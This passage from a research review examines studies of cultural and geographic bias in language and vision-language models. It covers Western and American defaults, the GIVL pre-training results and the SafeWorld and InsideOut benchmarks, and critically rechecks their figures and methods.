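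On the culture-free questions, models always did better in English. The average advantage was 0.79 on this scale, enough to turn a 50% chance in English into 31% in the local language. On local questions, this advantage shrank or disappeared. In Telugu and Nepali, for instance, models were 1.22 worse than in English on culture-free questions but only 0.27 worse on local ones. Zhang and colleagues count the difference, 0.95, as better access to local knowledge. This difference was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language. Even without this correction, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other two leading commercial models in the test mostly did better on local questions in the local language than in English.

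On this account, the models tested in GeoMLAMA may have held more information about Kenya in Swahili than their answers showed, because they handled Swahili poorly. But the direction of translation could produce some of the same effect. The culture-free questions were translated into the local languages, while the local questions were translated into English. If translations are slightly harder to answer than originals, this would lower the local-language scores on culture-free questions and the English scores on local ones. Native speakers checked the English versions and discarded poor ones, which should limit the problem.

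### A Western leaning in Arabic

Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, also used fill-in-the-blank sentences, but reached what looks like the opposite conclusion to GeoMLAMA's. They took 628 Arabic sentences from Twitter/X posts and collected 20,368 names of people, dishes, drinks, places and other things, each labelled Arab or Western. The setting was clearly Arab in 250 of the sentences, including one where the writer praises their own Arab cooking and says what they made today. The researchers paired Arab with Western names and counted how often a model gave the Western name a higher probability.

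That should almost never happen in an Arab setting, but it happened in about 40% to 60% of the pairs, which was no better than in neutral sentences. Models trained only on Arabic had the problem too, though usually less than multilingual ones. Adding a few Arab examples to the prompt helped most models, but a special marker for "Arab" did little.

A model that ignored culture would choose the Western name about half the time, so these scores show only that the models failed to take the Arab setting into account. That is a serious fault, but it is different from the preference for Western names that Naous and colleagues describe. Their other tests give stronger evidence of unequal treatment. Most models were better at picking out Western names than Arab ones in Arabic text, by up to 20 points for places, and in stories the models wrote in Arabic, characters with Arab names were more often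 poor. A follow-up, *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025), found that the gap in recognition was much smaller when the text was in English.

The researchers also looked for a cause in the training data, more thoroughly than the GeoMLAMA team had. They trained simple word-sequence models on six collections of Arabic text and gave each model the same test. The model trained on Arabic Wikipedia showed the most Western bias, largely because so many Wikipedia articles in Arabic are about Western subjects. The models trained on local news and tweets showed the least. This is loosely consistent with reporting bias, since an encyclopaedia has little reason to record the everyday details of its readers' lives.

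### Defaults in newer models

The closest modern counterpart to GeoMLAMA's test without country names did find an American default. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions, such as what the emergency phone number is, in 12 languages without naming a country. To account for answers that other countries share with the US, they calculated how often the American answer would also be right for the countries where people speak the language. Outside English, this was 26% of the time, but the models gave the American answer 50% of the time.

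In the most common case, 17.5% of responses, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one. The American answer replaced the local one in only 6.5%. In another 8.7%, the model picked the American option where several countries' answers were possible. The excess was much larger for questions about the state and about language (23 to 30 points) than for leisure and culture (7 points), which are closer to most of the customs in GeoMLAMA.

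The researchers compared models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuned models leaned more towards the United States, apparently because they listed more answers and the extra answer was usually the American one. All 11 of GeoMLAMA's main models were untuned and had to rank a fixed list of answers, so both findings could be right for the models tested. The newer result is the better guide to the chatbots people now use.

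A model can give a default answer of this kind even when it has the local fact. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. In their tests with four languages, models usually scored more than 10 points higher when an English prompt stated where the user lived than when the prompt's language was the only clue. However, naming the country also made the models' stories more alike and more stereotyped.

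Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, measured the effect across 75 countries, using 9,261 everyday situations such as what a host should do with a wrapped present. They asked three open models for advice. When no country was named, the advice fitted the customs of five English-speaking countries, including the United States and Britain, 22 to 26 points more often than those of the other countries. Naming the country cut this gap to 7 to 9 points. Most of the gap therefore came from the models defaulting to Western customs, but they were still less accurate about the other countries. A language model wrote the situations from a single reference work, the Cultural Atlas, so errors in either would carry over into the test. The country a model defaults to may also depend on the method used to identify it. Arif's team traced the internal processing of a small Llama model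 and found that it defaulted to the United States. *CulTrace* (2025), which also traces internal processing, found that one Llama model defaulted to Japan and a small Gemma model to the United States.

The form of the answer also mattered. When Arif and colleagues named the country and offered two options, the models chose the right one 76% to 87% of the time, but when the models had to write the advice themselves, it fitted local custom only 58% to 75% of the time.

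## Evidence from retraining models and from their written answers

If pre-training causes the gap on GD-VCR, better pre-training should narrow it. Yin, Chang and three Amazon researchers tested this in *GIVL* (Yin, Gao et al., 2023) by building their own vision-language model. Pre-training doesn't need labelled examples from every region. They decided against fine-tuning on such examples because most workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site come from the United States or India and may not know other cultures.

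### Two extra training tasks

The researchers trained GIVL on 3.17 million images, over 90% of them from Wikipedia, along with the text of the article section where each image appeared. They used only images with English captions, about 30% of the Wikipedia collection. As in earlier models, the basic training tasks were to fill in hidden words and to judge whether a text matched an image, and the researchers added two more tasks.

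In one training task, the model must classify a Wikipedia passage as describing what is in an image, something unrelated, or a different thing of the same kind. A passage about Jewish paper cuttings, paired with an image of Chinese ones, belongs in the third group. A program found such pairs by taking each thing's category from the first sentence of its Wikipedia article, which describes a torii, for instance, as a traditional Japanese gate. The task is meant to help a model link Christmas and Chinese New Year as festivals, so that it can apply some of what it has learned about one to the other while still learning how they differ.

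In the other task, the model has to detect whether the main object in an image has been swapped. Half the time, a program replaces the object with one that looks similar but belongs to an unrelated category. For example, it might replace a round, red paper cutting with a red frisbee. The program swaps the numbers that represent the object inside the model and doesn't change the picture itself. Shape and colour don't help, so the model has to work out from the context which object belongs.

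### What happened to the gap

The researchers fine-tuned GIVL on VCR and tested it on GD-VCR. They mainly compared it with VinVL, a 2021 model of the same size. They also retrained VinVL on GIVL's data without the two new tasks. The Western scores below are the published non-Western scores plus the published gaps.

| Model | Pre-training images | Training steps | Western | Non-Western | Gap (points) |
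|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinVL | 5.65 million | 2 million | 77.82% | 66.78% | 11.04 |
| VinVL, retrained on GIVL's data | 3.17 million | 500,000 | 74.91% | 66.45% | 8.46 |
| GIVL | 3.17 million | 500,000 | 74.55% | 68.41% | 6.14 |
| GIVL, trained for longer | 3.17 million | 1 million | 75.37% | 70.40% | 4.97 |

The gap between Western and non-Western accuracy fell from 11.04 points for VinVL to 6.14 for GIVL, but two-thirds of the reduction came from a drop of about 3 points in Western accuracy. Non-Western accuracy rose by only 1.6 points. GIVL answered 10 more of the 611 non-Western questions correctly than VinVL did, and 9 fewer of the 275 Western ones.

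The retrained VinVL is the fairer comparison. Switching VinVL to GIVL's data, with a quarter of the training steps, cut the gap by 2.6 points but did not raise non-Western accuracy. Adding the two new tasks then raised non-Western accuracy by about 2 points, or 12 questions, and reduced the number of correct Western answers by one. These last changes are the effect of the method itself, and they could be due to chance. A net gain of 12 questions exceeds a 95% margin of error only if exactly one model was right on at most 37 of the 611 questions. Two separately trained models that each miss a third of the questions probably differ on more than that.

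Other results suggest that the improvement is more likely to be real. On MaRVL, a set of true-or-false statements about pairs of non-Western pictures, GIVL scored 72.50% and the retrained VinVL scored 69.66%. The longer-trained GIVL also beat the original VinVL by 3.6 points on the non-Western part of GD-VCR, with half as many training steps as the original. However, the researchers did not train the retrained VinVL for as long as this version of GIVL.

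They also had the models label the household photographs from Dollar Street, choosing from 127 labels with no training for the task. GIVL got 27.25% right, and both versions of VinVL got just over 1%, barely above the 0.8% expected from guessing. GIVL had a gap of 5.5 points between regions. VinVL had almost no gap because it recognised almost nothing in any region.

Two gaps in the researchers' GD-VCR table, 10.42 points for VisualBERT and 7.28 for ViLBERT, were calculated differently from the rest. They are the Western score minus the average over all regions, including the West, while the other models' gaps subtract the non-Western average. Calculated the same way as the others, the gaps are 15.1 points for VisualBERT and 10.6 for ViLBERT. The VisualBERT figure fits the gaps that Yin and colleagues reported for that model in separate regions in 2021. The correction favours GIVL, since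 the original figure made ViLBERT look nearly as even across regions.

### Advice that fits local norms and laws

All these tests gave the model a fixed set of answers. In *SAFEWORLD*, Yin, Qiu, Chang and colleagues (2024) had models write advice instead. Their benchmark contains 2,342 queries about customs and laws in the world's 50 most populous countries. A user might mention plans to give someone a green hat, which is harmless in most places but offensive in China, where it suggests that the recipient's partner has been unfaithful.

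The researchers expected one of four types of response, depending on the query:

- If the user is about to break a norm or law in a named place, the model should help but point out the problem.
- If the user names no place, the model should cover the various places where the plan would cause trouble.
- If the user wants to rank two cultures or impose one group's rules on another, the model should decline.
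- If nothing is wrong, the model should simply help, without false alarms.

GeoMLAMA also left out the country to find a model's default answer, but it required the model to pick one answer. SafeWorld counts assuming a single country as a mistake.

A grading model extracts the norms and laws that each response mentions and compares them with the ones the researchers expected. Coverage is the share of expected norms that the response mentions. Faithfulness is the share of mentioned norms that were expected. Factuality is the share of mentioned norms that a second model, Command-R, can confirm on the web. In one example, about live-streaming a traditional ceremony in Egypt, a response mentioned eight norms, including both expected ones, so its coverage was 1 and its faithfulness was 0.25. Long, cautious answers therefore tend to score high on coverage and low on faithfulness.

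### Training on good and bad answers

The researchers then trained a small open model, Zephyr-7B, on 45,746 pairs, each containing a good and a bad answer to the same query. In 26,382 pairs, the bad answer used the right norm but was the wrong type of response, such as cheerful help with no warning. In the other 19,364, the bad answer was the right type of response but got the norm wrong, for example by claiming that green hats offend the elderly.

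They used a common method called direct preference optimisation. For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

−log σ( *β* × [ log( *p*(good) / *p*₀(good) ) − log( *p*(bad) / *p*₀(bad) ) ] )

Here *p* is the probability that the model now gives an answer, *p*₀ is the probability before this training, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity falls when the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one. The constant *β*, set to 0.01, controls how close the model stays to its starting point.

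| Model | Coverage | Faithfulness | Factuality | Right type of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B before this training | 0.167 | 0.088 | 0.521 | 0.278 |
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 0.141 | 0.560 | 0.268 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.380 | 0.162 | 0.617 | 0.285 |
| GPT-4-turbo with the expected norms in the prompt | 0.507 | 0.347 | 0.568 | 0.332 |
| Zephyr-7B after this training | 0.521 | 0.149 | 0.628 | 0.473 |

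GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo were OpenAI's leading models at the time, so beating them with a 7-billion-parameter model was a good result. Yin and colleagues write that their model surpasses both in all dimensions, but GPT-4-turbo did slightly better on faithfulness. Their model also had an advantage on response type because it had been trained on the four types and the OpenAI models had not. However, the researchers kept every norm in the test out of the training data.

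A version of the model trained only on wrong-type pairs was best at choosing the type of response (0.516), while a version trained only on wrong-norm pairs was best on factuality (0.676).

GPT-4o's coverage was 0.401 for Western countries and 0.310 for non-Western ones, a gap of about 9 points. The trained Zephyr model's coverage was 0.573 and 0.543, a gap of 3 points. Unlike GIVL, it beat the model it was compared with in both groups of countries. The researchers credit the smaller gap to training data that leaned towards non-Western countries, but they give no regional scores for Zephyr before the training, so its gap may already have been small.

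The regional scores are also hard to reconcile with the overall ones, because GPT-4o's overall coverage, 0.301, is lower than both its Western and its non-Western scores. Presumably the regional comparison leaves out queries that name no country, but the researchers do not explain this.

### GPT-4-turbo's part in the benchmark

The researchers relied on GPT-4-turbo at nearly every stage. It wrote the norms and the queries, extracted the norms from each response and classified each response by type. Three people from the relevant country checked each cultural norm. The researchers could not afford human checkers for the laws, so they used only AI models. Two annotators approved every query in the final test.

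The grading seems acceptable. On a sample of 60 responses, GPT-4-turbo's scores correlated with human scores at 0.70 for coverage, 0.80 for faithfulness and 0.94 for the type of response. The source of the norms is a bigger problem, because local people could reject false norms but nobody added the ones GPT-4-turbo had missed. If it has less information about everyday life in Ethiopia than in France, the benchmark leaves out the customs on which models would do worst, and the true gap is larger than the measured one.

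As a check on the grading, people from nine countries compared the trained model's answers to 160 of the queries with GPT-4o's. The trained model's winning rate was 18% to 20% higher for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This is good evidence that its answers were better, although GPT-4-turbo had written the questions. The ratings compare the models overall, so they aren't evidence about the gap between regions.

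### Interviews with locals and strangers

SafeWorld measures whether a model gets local norms right, while in *InsideOut*, Wan, Chen and Chang (2026) measure its stance. They asked models to play a journalist interviewing a local person about the local culture, and to write both the questions and the answers. Their benchmark, which a 2025 preprint called CultureLens, has 400 prompts for each of ten countries, made by combining four wordings with different names, ages and occupations.

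Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then classified each script by whether the interviewer's language suggested someone from outside the interviewee's culture. The test covered the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often each model's scripts showed an outsider stance.

| Model | United States | India | China | Papua New Guinea | Average of the nine other countries | Gap (points) |
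|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.50% | 50.91% | 42.22% | 72.53% | 58.22% | 51.72 |
| Llama 3.1 | 15.73% | 39.48% | 48.88% | 94.02% | 54.67% | 38.94 |
| Mistral | 4.71% | 20.63% | 46.44% | 84.97% | 57.10% | 52.39 |
| Qwen2.5 | 9.24% | 18.86% | 44.80% | 86.59% | 53.27% | 44.03 |
| DeepSeek | 21.01% | 47.69% | 51.61% | 79.19% | 60.22% | 39.21 |

The gap is the average for the nine other countries minus the American figure, so GPT-4o's is 58.22 − 6.50 = 51.72 points. Wan and colleagues also calculated the standard deviation across all ten countries, which was 18.93 points for GPT-4o. This would be zero if a model took the outsider stance equally often for all ten countries.

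These differences are much larger than any in GD-VCR or SafeWorld, and they appear in all five models. But they are evidence of an American stance rather than a Western one, because the list includes no other rich Western country. The test doesn't show whether GPT-4o would interview a Dane as an insider. Qwen and Mistral also treated India more like the United States than like Papua New Guinea.

### Making models criticise their own scripts

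Wan and colleagues first added relevant passages from Wikipedia or Reddit to GPT-4o's prompt. This did not reduce the gap, which suggests that a lack of knowledge is not the main cause.

Next they added ten guidelines to the prompt, such as avoiding stereotypes and asking equally deep questions of everyone. They also tried having the model revise its work. In the simplest version, it reviews its own script for unfairness and rewrites it. In another, one copy of the model criticises the script and another revises it. The most elaborate version repeats the review and rewriting for up to three rounds. The researchers tested these remedies on 500 of the prompts. These are the results for GPT-4o, with averages and gaps recalculated from the scores for each country:

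| Remedy | Outsider stance, United States | Outsider stance, nine other countries | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00% | 60.56% | 60.56 |
| Guidelines in the prompt | 48.84% | 85.70% | 36.86 |
| Self-review and rewrite | 71.74% | 84.42% | 12.68 |
| Separate critic and reviser | 65.91% | 87.40% | 21.49 |
| Up to three rounds of review | 80.43% | 92.94% | 12.51 |

The published gap without a remedy is 56.31, which does not match the scores for the individual countries. For GPT-4o, a single round of self-review worked about as well as the most elaborate version. It worked even better for Llama, reducing its gap by 89.70%, from 42.83 points to 4.41.

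The revisions narrowed the gap by making GPT-4o write about the United States as an outsider more often. It also took an outsider's stance towards the other nine countries more often than before, and it did not write more like an insider about Zambia or Pakistan. In the researchers' example, the first draft of an interview with an American writer brings up Thanksgiving as if everyone knew it. After the revisions, the interviewer asks how to explain Thanksgiving to someone unfamiliar with it.

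The instructions more or less guaranteed this outcome. One of the ten guidelines recommends almost exactly that question, and in the multi-round version, the reviewer looks for "insider positioning" as a fault to correct. The judge then counts the outsider language that the instructions asked for.

Another reason for doubt is that the rates before any remedy differ sharply between the full set of 4,000 prompts and the 500 that were supposed to be a random sample of it. Qwen's outsider rate for India was 18.86% on the full set and 47.37% on the sample, and Mistral's was 20.63% and 41.30%. With about 50 prompts per country, chance is unlikely to explain either difference.

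### Whether an outsider stance is a fault

A reporter writing in English for readers abroad should explain a ceremony in Papua New Guinea, but a reporter for an American newspaper need not explain Thanksgiving. The prompts don't say who the audience is or where the journalist is from. A model that writes as an American addressing Americans is filling in a missing detail, much as it does when it gives a default answer, and so it describes other cultures as an outsider.

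Wan and colleagues define fairness as taking the same stance towards every culture. They argue that a model that writes as an insider to only one culture will over-represent that culture's values, but they do not object to the outsider stance itself. By their measures, a model would be perfectly fair if it wrote about every culture as an insider or about every culture as an outsider, though readers in Lusaka might well prefer the insider.

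The vocabulary of the scripts is better evidence of a fault. The words most typical of the American interviews included "individualism", "inclusion" and "immigrants". For China they included "filial", "dragon" and "lantern", and for Papua New Guinea "tribes" and "headdresses". An interviewer can be an outsider without asking a Chinese entrepreneur about lanterns. But this comparison has limits too, because the prompts asked for interviews about culture, and the American list also includes "jazz".

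To check the judge, o4-mini, two students labelled 100 of GPT-4o's scripts by hand. The students' agreement with each other was 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement among the students and o4-mini was 0.53. This is probably a little high, because the researchers chose o4-mini from seven candidates for agreeing best with the students. The other six scored between −0.16 and 0.38.

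Random mistakes by such a judge would shrink the difference between countries, so they cannot explain a jump from 6.5% to 72.5%. A consistent bias could explain part of it. If o4-mini shares GPT-4o's American default, it may treat an unexplained reference to Thanksgiving as normal but not an equally unexplained reference to a Zambian ceremony. The check included only about ten scripts per country, too few to rule this out. The students also judged whether the interviewer sounded like an outsider, not whether a Zambian reader would mind.
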